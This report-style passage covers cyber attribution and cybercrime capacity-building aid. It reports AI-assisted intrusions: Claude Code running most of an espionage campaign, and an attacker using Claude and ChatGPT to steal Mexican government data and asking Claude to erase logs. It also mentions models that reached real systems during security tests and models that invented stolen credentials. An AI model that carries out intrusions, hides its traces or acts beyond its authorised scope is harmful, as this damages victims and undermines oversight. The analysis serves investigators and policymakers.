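Bangladesh could examine its own servers, the forged payment orders and part of the money trail, but it could not have searched those email accounts. The United States sanctioned Park and his employer on the day it announced the charges, and the EU sanctioned the employer in 2020. But a Philippine court convicted a bank branch manager of money laundering in January 2019 without needing proof of who wrote the malware.

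Attribution was easier for Costa Rica, at least at first, because the attackers identified themselves. In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, claimed an attack on the finance ministry, demanded $10 million and published stolen files. Criminals sometimes claim attacks they did not carry out, but the ministry could compare the published files with its own, so it had a usable attribution within days. Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Spain and Israel helped with the response.

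That answer was a gang, Conti, which had declared its support for the Russian government two months earlier. Some people suspected a political motive, but no public evidence showed that Moscow had ordered the attack. Governments could respond without Costa Rica first settling whether it had. In May Costa Rica declared a national emergency, and the United States offered up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. The United States and Britain sanctioned members of the wider network in 2023.

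On 15 July 2022, a cyberattack that destroyed data forced Albania's government to close its online services. Albania brought in Microsoft's incident response team and the FBI, and on 7 September it accused Iran of the attack and cut diplomatic relations. Iran denied involvement. Mandiant, an American security firm, had published a more cautious assessment in August, stating with moderate confidence that the attackers were acting in support of Iranian goals.

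Microsoft published its reasons for blaming Iran the day after Albania cut diplomatic ties with the country. Its investigators had seen the attackers operating from Iran, and had found tools, data-wiping code and a digital certificate that known Iranian groups had used before. Albania could check the damage and the route into its network, which the attackers had first entered about 14 months before the destructive attack. It depended on Microsoft and the US government to compare the attack with other operations, because only they had seen enough of them.

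The United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry on 9 September. Around the same time, a new attack hit the Albanian police's border systems. Albanian prosecutors later accused five government IT officials, the only suspects they could reach, of neglecting security and sought house arrest for them.

All three victims could document the harm, but two needed outsiders to identify who had caused it. These cases were unusually favourable because the United States had its own reasons to pursue North Korea, Iran and Conti. A country attacked by a group that no major power cares about would probably get less help.

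### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and disclosed the campaign two months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including government agencies in several countries, and a few confirmed intrusions.

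The evidence is strong on the first two questions. Anthropic had records of the conversations, and at the busiest times the attackers' software made several requests per second, faster than any person could type. The company estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. That percentage is harder to check than the speed because Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided up the work to calculate it.

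The evidence Anthropic published on the other two questions is thin. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group (Fortune, 2025), but its 13-page account gives no reasons for that conclusion. The account also lists no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts raised this objection and that the Chinese embassy in Washington declined to comment.

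Anthropic may well have had good reasons for its accusation that it could not publish without helping the attackers, but outsiders can't tell whether those reasons were strong or weak. Its 2026 report describes what appears to be the same campaign as "suspected" state-sponsored. That might be loose wording or a change of mind, and a government that had repeated the original accusation would want to know which.

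No government had publicly described the intrusions before Anthropic did. Some may have detected them and kept quiet, as intelligence agencies often do. The company says it notified affected organisations "as appropriate", so it may not have told all 30 targets. A notified victim could confirm from its own servers that somebody had broken in, but not that the intruder had used Claude or worked for China.

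Investigators still needed the victims' records, because Claude sometimes made things up. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. An investigator who relied only on the developer's logs could count break-ins that never happened. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data in its investigation, which is another reason for someone else to check the findings.

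### The theft of Mexican government data

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, uncovered the Mexican case while searching online for traces of active hackers. It found material that one hacker had left exposed, including long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a Bloomberg article, reports Gambit's conclusion that the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data from federal, state and city bodies. The attacker used Claude to find weaknesses and automate the theft, and also used ChatGPT for further help.

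Gambit announced its findings in late February 2026 and published a technical report on 10 April, by which time its account had grown. The first reports described about a month of activity, whereas Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes activity involving nine agencies over two and a half months, ending in mid-February. Press reports also differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

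There is no public sign that the Mexican government knew of the campaign before Gambit announced it. At the end of December, around the time the campaign started, the tax authority denied a different alleged breach, involving 120,000 digital tax receipts for sale on the dark web (Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025)). After Gambit's announcement, the authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The national electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks were affected.

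These denials could be sincere but wrong, because an intruder who logs in with an employee's password leaves much the same log entry as the employee would. Valverde's *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (2026) reports that Mexico's anticorruption ministry opened inquiries into whether the data had left through outside access or through insiders misusing their credentials, which suggests that the ministry took this possibility seriously. With Gambit's conversations, officials could search for a particular command on a particular server instead of reviewing the logs generally. It is not publicly known whether Gambit gave the conversations to the agencies.

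Outsiders have confirmed some of Gambit's claims much better than others:

| Claim | Support from others | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker used Claude and ChatGPT | Anthropic and OpenAI both banned accounts | How much ChatGPT contributed |
| The attacker broke into Monterrey's water utility | A second security firm, Dragos, examined the evidence | Gambit had asked Dragos to help |
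| The attacker stole tax and voter records | No public confirmation from the agencies | Whether the data came from those agencies, and how |
| Nobody has linked the attacker to a known group | Dragos found no overlap with groups it tracks | The attacker's identity |

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is the best corroboration of Gambit's account. Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, analysed more than 350 items, mostly AI-written attack scripts. It concluded that the attacker had seriously compromised the utility's office network and had tried and failed to reach the systems that run the water supply. This is a useful check on Gambit's reading of the evidence, but a weaker check on where the evidence came from, because Dragos joined an investigation Gambit had already started.

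OpenAI's statement conflicts with the findings of Gambit and Dragos. The company said that its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Gambit found that the attacker had used an OpenAI model to produce 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers, and Dragos also found that OpenAI's models had processed stolen data. Both accounts might be partly true if the models refused openly hostile requests but summarised documents that looked harmless. OpenAI's logs could resolve this, but the company has an interest in protecting its reputation.

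Gambit's largest number, 195 million taxpayer records, exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million, so it cannot be a count of living taxpayers. The records cover companies as well as individuals, and may include duplicates or people who have died.

Later evidence came from Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks. It investigated an intrusion at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026 and traced servers that the attackers were still using in June, with addresses that seemed to refer to federal ministries. Unit 42 discusses this activity together with Gambit's findings. It also published the addresses and certificate fingerprints, so any Mexican agency can search for them. Its evidence of AI use is mixed. One server hosted a program for chatting with several AI models, which is a fairly good clue. Unit 42 also cites the attackers' trial and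 error with scripts, which is weaker evidence because people without AI work like that too.

None of this has produced a public accusation against a named person. In October 2026 the anticorruption ministry reported failures to protect personal data at the tax authority and other bodies, according to El Imparcial's *IMSS, SAT y SHF* (2026), but it is unclear whether any of these failures relates to the AI-assisted campaign. Mexico's federal prosecutors did not bring charges over an ordinary cyberattack either. *FGR da carpetazo a la investigación sobre hackeo a Pemex* (Martínez, 2026) reported that they had closed their case on the 2019 attack on Pemex, the state oil company.

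### When no developer has a record

Both cases depended on a copy of the attackers' conversations with a model. Anthropic had one on its servers, and in Mexico the attacker left one where strangers could find it. If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no chance to notice the misuse, and investigators have no user account that might lead them to a person and no independent record to compare with any logs they seize.

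Investigators can still use the traces on the suspect's computer, if they can find the suspect. They can also ask the companies that rented the suspect servers or handled the payments. If the suspect rented a machine to run the model, or used a company that hosts open-weight models for its customers, that company may have records. Guessing the model from the style of its output is much less reliable, particularly if someone has retrained the model or edited the output.

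Attackers can also combine models. The security firm Straiker reported in October 2026 that a group with possible links to Mexico had used Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America (El Punto Crítico's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026)). American companies make Claude and Grok, and Moonshot AI in China makes Kimi. A victim's government might need records from all three companies, and Moonshot would have none if the group had downloaded Kimi and run it privately.

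Developers can report only the misuse they see, which biases what the public knows about AI misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. Developers' threat reports may therefore describe the less careful attackers, and a government should not treat the lack of a developer's report as evidence that no AI was involved.

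### When nobody intended the break-in

Even if investigators prove which agent entered a ministry's server and which company was running it, there may be no crime, since illegal access usually requires intent.

Existing law easily covers a criminal who tells an agent to break into a system, because the agent is his tool. His prompts may be unusually good evidence of intent. In the Mexican case, the attacker said he was doing authorised security testing, but also asked Claude to delete logs and hide its command history. According to the transcript that Gambit provided, Claude replied that a legitimate tester has no need to hide.

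Attribution is difficult when the operator intended something lawful. El Universal's *Ahora IA de Anthropic accede sin autorización a sistemas de tres organizaciones* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic later explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. On that account, nobody intended an attack on a real company, since the staff meant the target to be simulated.

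Prosecutors could try to prove a weaker mental state. In some countries it is enough that a person foresaw the harm and went ahead anyway, which lawyers call recklessness or, in many civil-law systems, *dolus eventualis*. An engineer who had watched earlier agents escape and ran the same test again might meet this standard. Negligence covers people who should have foreseen the harm, but few countries punish negligent hacking.

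Charging the company instead may not help. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to make companies liable for cybercrimes, including when poor supervision made a crime possible. But it assumes that the offence was committed by a natural person acting under the company's authority, and an AI agent is not a natural person. National law can be broader, as Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would be.

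If nobody directed an AI agent's break-in, the useful evidence for an investigator is about who gave the agent internet access, who switched off its safeguards, and who had seen earlier warnings. That evidence is in staff messages and test plans rather than in the agent's logs. An innocent operator would need the same evidence to answer the suspicion that blaming the agent is a convenient excuse.

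Responsibility might be easier to establish against a state. Under the International Law Commission's articles, whatever a state's agencies do counts as the state's conduct, and intent is not generally required. If a military unit's AI agent entered a foreign hospital's network, the victim would probably not have to show that an officer intended this. No court has tested this, and the specific rule the state broke might still require intent.

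### Can a government rely on someone else's attribution?

Almost everyone who offers a small state an attribution has something to gain from it. Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before its Mexican findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, and a dramatic discovery is good publicity for a new security company. Anthropic used its espionage report to argue that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. An allied government may have its own quarrel with the accused state and may keep its best evidence secret. If the small state then makes the accusation, it will bear any retaliation.

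AI has also made an operation's sophistication a weaker sign of who is behind it. Analysts used to take a complex operation against many targets as evidence of a well-funded state, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable guide because individuals with AI can run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. A vendor's attribution of an attack to a government therefore deserves less trust than it would have a few years ago if it is based mainly on how sophisticated the attack was.

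An interested party can still be right, and others can check its work if it publishes enough. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean tools, and some early analyses pointed to North Korea. Researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky examined the samples and showed that someone had forged the resemblance. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Americans did not see Kaspersky as neutral, but other analysts could repeat the comparison without having to trust the company.

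Corroboration is useful only to the extent that the sources are independent. Two firms that study the same exposed files can catch each other's mistakes in interpretation, but both will be wrong if the files are fake. Anthropic says that its attribution of a 2026 espionage operation is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Microsoft had also described part of the method in July. This support makes the claim considerably stronger than the unexplained one from 2025, although analysts who have already read a public accusation may be more inclined to agree with it.

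An attribution supplied by another party seems good enough for warning other potential victims, and often for a public statement that gives its level of confidence. It can support sanctions if the supplier lets the government see the underlying evidence and use it in court if a sanctioned person sues. It will rarely support a conviction by itself, because a prosecutor would need the original records, obtained through a channel that the court accepts, and a witness whom the defence can question.

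A government with few analysts can still ask a vendor or an ally which data it saw, which other suspects it ruled out and why, and which of its claims the victim can test itself. The government can also publish separate answers to the four questions. Mexico's tax authority, for instance, could say which of the reported commands it looked for on its servers and what it found, and leave the claims about Claude and the attacker's identity to the companies that made them.

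## What two decades of cybercrime training and aid achieved

A government with too few analysts to check someone else's attribution can ask for help training more. Wealthy states have offered such help with cybercrime, called capacity building, for about two decades. The aid has reached almost every country, and cybercrime laws spread quickly over the same period, but there is much less evidence that the aid has improved investigations.

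### From a treaty to a training office

The Budapest Convention, which took effect in July 2004, commits its parties to make certain acts crimes and to give investigators powers over electronic evidence. Many states needed help with both, and the Council of Europe began supporting them in about 2006. Alexander Seger, a Council of Europe official, recalls in *C-PROC at 10* that at a UN meeting in early 2013, capacity building was the one response to cybercrime that won broad agreement. He then proposed an office solely for this work. Romania offered to host it, and the Cybercrime Programme Office opened in Bucharest in April 2014 with Seger as its head.

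Much of its work outside Europe has come through three projects called GLACY (Global Action on Cybercrime), which the EU and the Council of Europe fund jointly. The first ran from 2013 to 2016. The second, GLACY+, supported about twenty countries in Africa, Asia, the Pacific and Latin America, some of which act as "hubs" that share their experience with neighbours, according to the Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Extended (GLACY)+*. The third, GLACY-e, has a budget of €13.3 million and runs until December 2028, with INTERPOL as a partner (Council of Europe, *GLACY-e*, 2025).

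The office's funding has been modest for a worldwide effort. According to Seger, it raised more than €60 million in its first ten years and supported more than 130 countries. That averages roughly €46,000 per country per year, although priority countries received far more. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that by December 2025 the office had 47 staff and seven projects under way, with combined multi-year budgets of €40.8 million.

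The office counts its work in "activities", which include workshops, courses, exercises and conferences. It supported 294 in 2025 and has supported about 2,700 since 2014. The 2025 figures for the seven projects add up to 401, presumably because several projects often support the same event. Adding up results across donors could lead to the same kind of double counting.

### Laws first, then people, then cases

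A "theory of change" is an aid agency's account of how its spending is supposed to lead to results. In the Council of Europe's work on cybercrime, the process normally starts when a government asks to join the Budapest Convention. Seger explains that the office treats this request as proof of political commitment, and that the country can then draw on the full range of support. Experts help it revise its laws. Investigators, prosecutors and judges take courses, and officials learn to work with companies and foreign police. This should improve investigations and eventually make people safer from cybercrime.

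It makes sense to begin with laws because police can't charge anyone with conduct that is not a crime, and a court may reject evidence that they had no power to collect. But the Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013* (2026) notes that some governments hold back from adopting laws because their authorities could not apply them. Training a few officials early may therefore help a law to pass.

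The last step, from trained officials to solved cases, is the least certain. Aid can succeed at every earlier step and still lead to few solved cases, because an investigator who has learned to examine a phone also needs a working laboratory, a prosecutor who understands the result, and often a response from a company abroad.

### How far cybercrime laws have spread

The Council of Europe has tracked national laws since 2013. It counts a state as having laws "largely in place" if they correspond to most of the relevant articles of the Convention. The table gives the number of states with such laws in January 2013 and December 2025.

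| Region | States | Offences, 2013 | Offences, 2025 | Evidence powers, 2013 | Evidence powers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 34 | 5 | 27 |
| Americas | 35 | 10 | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Asia | 42 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Europe | 48 | 38 | 46 | 31 | 37 |
| Oceania | 14 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| World | 193 | 70 | 134 | 50 | 104 |

This is fast progress, especially in Africa, where the number of states with the main offences rose more than fivefold. Specific powers for securing electronic evidence have spread more slowly. In 2025, 89 states still lacked most of these powers, and many of those states relied on general search and seizure rules. In Asia, fewer than a third of states had the specific powers.

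The Council of Europe calls its survey "cursory" and warns that a state with laws largely in place may not fully comply with the Convention. Some changes in the figures seem to reflect different judgements of the same laws. For example, the number of European states with evidence powers fell from 39 in 2018 to 37 in 2025, and it seems unlikely that two countries repealed them. Many draft laws have sat in parliaments for years, and some governments have passed a law without the regulations needed to put it into effect.

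Police capacity is far behind legislation. Half of African states have the main legal powers to collect evidence, but nearly all the African agencies that INTERPOL surveyed were short of forensic tools. A state can pass a modern cybercrime law well before it has the people and equipment to use it.

### The evaluation of 2018–2021

The most detailed public assessment of this work is an evaluation that the Council of Europe (2023) commissioned from the firm Bridges Consulting. It covers the Council's work on cybercrime and human trafficking from 2018 to 2021. The evaluators read more than 300 documents, interviewed 135 people and received 292 survey responses. They concluded that the cybercrime work had been "highly successful".

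Nine cybercrime projects were active in the period, with a combined budget of €50.6 million. The evaluators counted 58 outcomes from these projects in the documents. They also counted the outcomes of ten anti-trafficking projects this way.

| | Cybercrime | Anti-trafficking |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 9 | 10 |
| Combined budget | €50.6 million | €5.6 million |
| Outcomes in legislation | 30 | 4 |
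| Outcomes in policy | 4 | 5 |
| Outcomes in working practice | 3 | 13 |
| Stronger institutions | 13 | 3 |
| Cooperation between organisations | 8 | 11 |
| Total outcomes | 58 | 36 |

The evaluators classed outcomes as "immediate" if they were steps towards reform, such as greater capacity or a text that officials had endorsed, and "intermediate" if they changed a state's laws, policies or practices. In cybercrime, 23 of the 30 legislative outcomes reached the intermediate level, compared with only one of the three outcomes in working practice.

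By the evaluators' stricter measure, €50.6 million of projects produced one recorded change in how officials work. That probably understates what the projects achieved. Six of the nine were still running, most of the available reports left out the latest period, and the pandemic disrupted about half of the four years. Documents are also more likely to record a new law than a detective who has started to preserve evidence properly.

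The anti-trafficking projects cost about €155,000 per outcome, compared with €870,000 for the cybercrime projects, but these figures aren't a fair test of efficiency because one outcome may be a national law and another a new contact between two offices. The cybercrime projects also covered whole regions or the world, and their budgets included work outside the four years.

Changes in working practice made up 13 of the 36 anti-trafficking outcomes but only 3 of the 58 in cybercrime. The trafficking convention also has a group of independent experts who visit each country, publish a report and later return. The evaluators linked this monitoring to another 76 changes in practice between late 2016 and 2021, though they relied largely on what states reported and did not check whether the changes were adequate. The Budapest Convention has a lighter system in which member states assess one another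 remotely, and these assessments stopped for about four years while the responsible committee negotiated the Second Additional Protocol. Regular visits may well push officials to change what they do, but the two fields differ in too many ways for these figures to prove it.

There are other reasons to partly discount the verdict of "highly successful". The evaluators did not assess the quality of the new laws. They visited four countries, of which only Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco were among the main recipients of the cybercrime projects. They cited 22.8 million results from a Bing search for "cybercrime and convention" as one sign of the Convention's influence. Council of Europe managers also sat on the group that commented on the methods and the final report, which is common in aid evaluations but may have discouraged harsh conclusions.

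The evaluators were more critical of how the Council of Europe sets its targets. The cybercrime division met 12 of its 16 official targets on time, but several of these were only numbers of activities, such as 60 in support of better legislation, which an office can carry out without anyone learning anything. The evaluators recommended measuring changes in law, policy and practice instead of setting targets for activities.

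### Aid alone did not change laws

In 37 of the 41 countries with survey answers, respondents said the country had changed its laws to fit the Budapest Convention. To find out why, the evaluators used Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which involves recording whether each factor was present in each case and then looking for combinations associated with success. They considered ten factors, including the Council of Europe's aid, its assessments, media coverage and pressure from civil society.

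Researchers found that aid and assessment were "very relevant" but not sufficient for countries to change their cybercrime laws. No single factor was present in every country that did so. Media coverage and a government policy that already included action on cybercrime best supported the Council of Europe's efforts. Where countries changed their laws without its aid or without an assessment, pressure from civil society, business and other international organisations also mattered.

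In a survey of the Council of Europe's own staff working on cybercrime, 79% rated the Council's aid "entirely relevant" to legal change, while 11% gave media pressure the same rating.

The finding that aid alone was not enough is plausible, but the ranking of the other factors is weakly supported. Ten yes-or-no factors can combine in 1,024 ways, and the evaluators studied only 41 countries. Only four of these, Argentina, Costa Rica, Germany and Panama, reported no change, so there are very few cases to compare with the successes. Germany ratified the Convention in 2009 and may have had nothing left to change.

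### Evidence beyond attendance

Researchers at Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and at Royal Holloway, University of London, have been working on better ways to measure this kind of aid. In *Evaluating cyber capacity building*, an interview on the website of the security company NRD Cyber Security, Carolin Weisser Harris and Phil Sheriff distinguish three kinds of result. An output is what a project delivers directly, such as trained people or a new law. An outcome is a resulting change in behaviour, such as prosecutions under that law. An impact is the longer-term effect, such as less cybercrime.

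By these definitions, all of the legislative "outcomes" in the Council of Europe's evaluation are outputs, as are most of the results that donors publish. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime*, a summary of the GLACY projects from 2016 to 2024, lists 129 countries reached, 44 countries supported on legislation, 25 new parties to the Convention and more than 235 professionals trained in international cooperation, which is fewer than two for each country reached. The evaluation of 2018–2021 included GLACY+, but the project continued for more than two years after that period.

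British aid has similar gaps. The British foreign ministry's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)* covers its £4.5 million programme in Africa. The programme paid for courses on digital forensics and evidence handling in Kenya and Nigeria, and for training South African police recruits, among other things. The reviewers rated all eleven outputs 4 but progress towards outcomes "Amber". They reported no test scores or figures on how many trainees had stayed in their jobs. They recommended clear indicators for every output and outcome, and told the ministry to keep tracking results until at least March 2026.

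The simplest way to check learning is to test people before and after a course, and the Council of Europe has some of what this requires. In 2025 its project in south-eastern Europe worked on certification schemes for police and judicial trainers. Its "Cyber Games" let teams of practitioners compete on simulated investigations, and participants from North Africa and the Middle East were among the top performers in such contests. These results are evidence of skill, but countries presumably send their best people, who may have been good before the training.

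**Training trainers.** Many projects train local instructors, who then teach their colleagues. In 2025 the GLACY-e project expanded the pools of national trainers in Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic and Ghana, and helped to add cybercrime to the courses at Colombia's judicial academies. The Council of Europe's *Global Action on Cybercrime Enhanced (GLACY-e)* describes an informal network that has linked judicial trainers from different countries since January 2021. The useful measure would be how many courses the trainers teach after foreign funding ends, and how well their students do.

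The Council of Europe's *About C-PROC* says that the office has made thousands of officials more skilled, and that successful investigations around the world often depend on laws, skills and tools it provided. It doesn't say how many investigations. In a 2025 operation in Asia that GLACY-e supported, investigators identified and prioritised cases involving 136 children and 70 suspects. This is closer to a measurable result, but specialists from several countries worked on the operation together, so it doesn't show what the participants would achieve at home.

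Crime statistics are a poor measure of what training and aid achieved. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #39 From Research to Action Cybercrime Justice in Africa* (2025) summarises research in Namibia, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Uganda, which found that cybercrime is under-documented because so many victims do not report it. If training makes police more helpful, more victims may report crimes, which would raise recorded crime. Convictions are a somewhat better measure, but they also depend on prosecutors, judges and how many offenders the authorities can reach.

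**National maturity.** The Oxford centre's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model rates countries on matters such as laws, skills and technical standards. The centre has published papers on whether maturity makes a difference at national level, for example by linking it to gross domestic product (GDP). Such a link is hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford more security and would score well even if security did nothing for their economies. Statisticians can adjust for wealth, but probably not for everything else that well-run states have in common. Even if maturity did improve outcomes, it would still be unclear whether foreign training had raised maturity.

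### Which designs could show cause

| Design | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test before and after a course | Whether participants learned the material | They may forget it or never use it |
| The same mock case a year later | Whether the skill lasted | People who have left do not take it |
| Real case files before and after training | Whether the unit's work improved | A new law or new equipment may be the reason |
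| Countries with aid compared to countries without | Whether aid and reform go together | Willing governments are more likely to ask for aid |
| Random choice of who trains first | Whether the training caused the improvement | Needs many participants and a patient donor |

Comparing countries is an especially weak way to measure what this aid achieved. A government normally has to ask to join the Convention before it gets the full range of support, so the recipients already wanted reform. Few countries are left to compare them with, because the Council of Europe counts 186 of 193 UN member states as having taken part in its cybercrime activities. The number of states with the main cybercrime offences in law rose from 70 to 134, but it is therefore unclear how many would have passed such laws anyway. Some surely would have, because they faced the same rise in online fraud as other countries.

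Police training can be tested by random assignment. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran randomised trials of police reforms, including training, across stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan. A police academy that can teach only half of a country's stations this year could draw lots to decide which half goes first. A year later, it could give officers from both halves the same mock case and have examiners mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. The second half would then train, so no station would miss out.

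This would work for first responders, prosecutors or judges, because there are many of them, but not for a forensic unit of eight people or a national law. For those, the best option is probably to have outsiders regularly review a sample of case files, and to accept some doubt about what caused any change.

Weisser Harris and Sheriff say that better evaluation needs donors to pay for it, the organisations that run the projects to staff it, and recipients to give access to data. Each has a reason to hesitate, because evaluation takes money away from courses and police forces may not want foreigners to see how many cases they lose.

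### Departing staff, overlapping donors and expired licences

Critics say that such aid trains people for their next employer. A police officer who can analyse malware can usually earn more at a bank. If a quarter of the staff left each year, a unit of eight would have only three or four of its original members after three years. There is little public data on how many trained officers leave, but the evaluation shows how low pay affected the Council of Europe's own project staff. A survey found that the Council paid them 43% less, on average, than other organisations in the same places paid for similar jobs. It had trouble keeping and replacing staff in Bucharest until it raised their pay by 40%.

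Moving courses into national academies is a sensible response, because an academy can keep teaching after trained officers leave. Those officers can still help, since one who now works in a bank's fraud department may send the police better evidence. But training cannot raise police salaries. Seger also writes that many of the achievements would not have happened without committed individuals who drove reforms in their own countries, and such people are hard to replace.

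Donors may also duplicate one another's work. Britain paid to train Nigerian judges and prosecutors in digital evidence while Nigeria was also a GLACY country, and Kenya, which also received British training, joined GLACY-e in 2025. The courses may have complemented each other, since a judge can benefit from more than one. The evaluators heard praise for the Council of Europe's coordination with other organisations. Donors can also look up one another's projects in a public database, the Cybil Portal, which has an entry for *GLACY+ (Global Action on Cybercrime Extended)*. But a list of projects and countries doesn't show whether the same officers attend every course. The recipient government is best placed to know that, and could keep a register of who has learned what.

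Donated forensic equipment becomes much less useful when its software licence expires and the recipient can't pay for the next one. Donors could reduce the problem by paying for several years of licences, or by teaching free tools alongside commercial ones. The aid programmes also depend on funding that can stop. In January 2025 the United States told the Council of Europe it was pausing its funding, and it lifted the pause in March. The Octopus Project, which pays for much of the office's work with countries that are joining the Convention, has no secure funding beyond 2026.

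### When governments turn laws and tools on their critics

Some governments use cybercrime laws against journalists and opponents. In June 2020 a court in Manila convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of "cyber libel", an offence in the Philippines' cybercrime law of 2012. The Philippines was a priority country for GLACY+ at the time. The Philippine parliament added this offence, which is not in the Budapest Convention. But the case shows that a country can adopt the Convention's standards and still have a cybercrime law that threatens the press. Counting the states that have the right offences does not reveal what else their laws contain.

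Forensic tools can do more direct harm. Amnesty International reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had used a phone-extraction tool from the Israeli company Cellebrite to unlock a journalist's phone and then installed spyware on it. Serbia had received Cellebrite tools through an aid project funded by Norway. Cellebrite later said it had stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Expiring licences make donated equipment harder to keep in use, but they can also let a supplier withdraw a tool from a police force that abuses it.

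The evaluation of the Council of Europe's work found no negative unintended effects. This is weak reassurance, because the evaluators were asked only for anecdotal evidence and noted that people found the question hard to answer. Digital rights groups also complained to them that nobody had listened to their views on the Second Additional Protocol, and the evaluators recommended a permanent forum for such groups.

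It seems better to vary aid with the risk of abuse than to refuse it to every repressive government. The Council of Europe's projects work with Azerbaijan and Egypt, which both imprison journalists. Refusing aid would also abandon the victims of fraud and child abuse in those countries, and the governments can buy phone-extraction tools without a donor. Teaching judges to question digital evidence is fairly safe almost anywhere, and the Council of Europe has also run a course for defence lawyers in Moldova. Extraction tools should go only to forces that need a judge's permission to use them and that keep records an outsider can inspect.

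Donors also need to assess human rights risks before they start. British rules require this for aid to foreign police or courts. The FCDO's reviewers listed the requirement among their "key lessons", which suggests that at least one project had started without an assessment. They also told the programme to add human rights to the risks it monitors.

### What the record supports for AI investigations

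States can improve their legal position before they have AI laws by adopting the Budapest Convention's evidence powers. These powers would help with both AI incidents and ordinary cybercrime, so they would be useful even if serious AI incidents turned out to be rare. Governments should expect adoption to take years, and the evaluation suggests that foreign experts will achieve little where cybercrime is not already on the national agenda. Press coverage of an AI incident may be a good opportunity to propose a stalled reform.

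The existing network can deliver AI courses quickly. In 2025 it held workshops in Chile to develop training modules on AI and cybercrime, and a regional meeting in eastern Europe on using AI in investigations. Adding AI to courses that national academies already teach should be cheaper than creating a separate programme. Many of the skills investigators need for an AI case, such as hashing a file or writing a preservation request, are the same as for any other case.

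The record does not support assuming that people who attend these courses will be able to investigate an AI incident. AI training is new enough for donors to build in the measurement that cybercrime training mostly lacked. Before the course, trainers could give each participant an AI agent's activity log and a conflicting server log, and ask them to find the discrepancy and draft a request to the developer. Repeating the exercise with different logs a year later would show what participants had retained. Donors should also expect to revise an AI course more often than one on disk imaging, which makes a single course with no follow-up an even worse investment.

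The number of countries with AI incident laws would be as misleading a measure of capacity as the number with cybercrime laws. Independent experts would learn more by visiting agencies. They could ask an agency to work through a simulated incident, then return two years later to check whether it had fixed the faults they found. The anti-trafficking experience is only suggestive, but it makes this worth trying.

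AI companies may offer to pay for some of this training. Businesses helped to fund the Council of Europe's cybercrime projects between 2006 and 2014, and the evaluators thought the money was important for the early conferences. They also judged that the Council's five-step check on donors protected it from undue pressure. AI developers would need stricter limits, because the trainees may later have to investigate the company that paid for their course. A developer could reasonably contribute money, sample logs and engineers to explain them, as long as somebody else chooses the teachers and decides what they teach.

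## Sharing investigators, laboratories and findings between countries

A cybercrime unit of eight people cannot employ an expert on language models just in case of a serious AI incident, so it will have to borrow one. Police forces already borrow analysts, software and training from one another and from private companies. Aviation rules go further and let a country that builds no aircraft lead the investigation of a crash on its territory and call on the manufacturer's country for help.

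### INTERPOL's joint operations in Africa

INTERPOL's African Cybercrime Operations Desk, which the British government funds, gathers intelligence, trains officers and coordinates operations. During an operation, police in many countries pursue the same kinds of crime over several weeks, but INTERPOL itself makes no arrests.

| Operation | Dates | Countries | Arrests | Money recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
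| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 18 African countries and the United Kingdom | 1,209 | $97.4 million |
| Contender 3.0 | July to August 2025 | 14 | 260 | $2.8 million |
| Sentinel | 27 October to 27 November 2025 | 19 | 574 | About $3 million |
| Red Card 2.0 | 8 December 2025 to 30 January 2026 | 16 | 651 | Over $4.3 million |
| Serengeti III | 29 June to 31 August 2026 | 20 African countries and the United States | 1,462 | Over $105 million |

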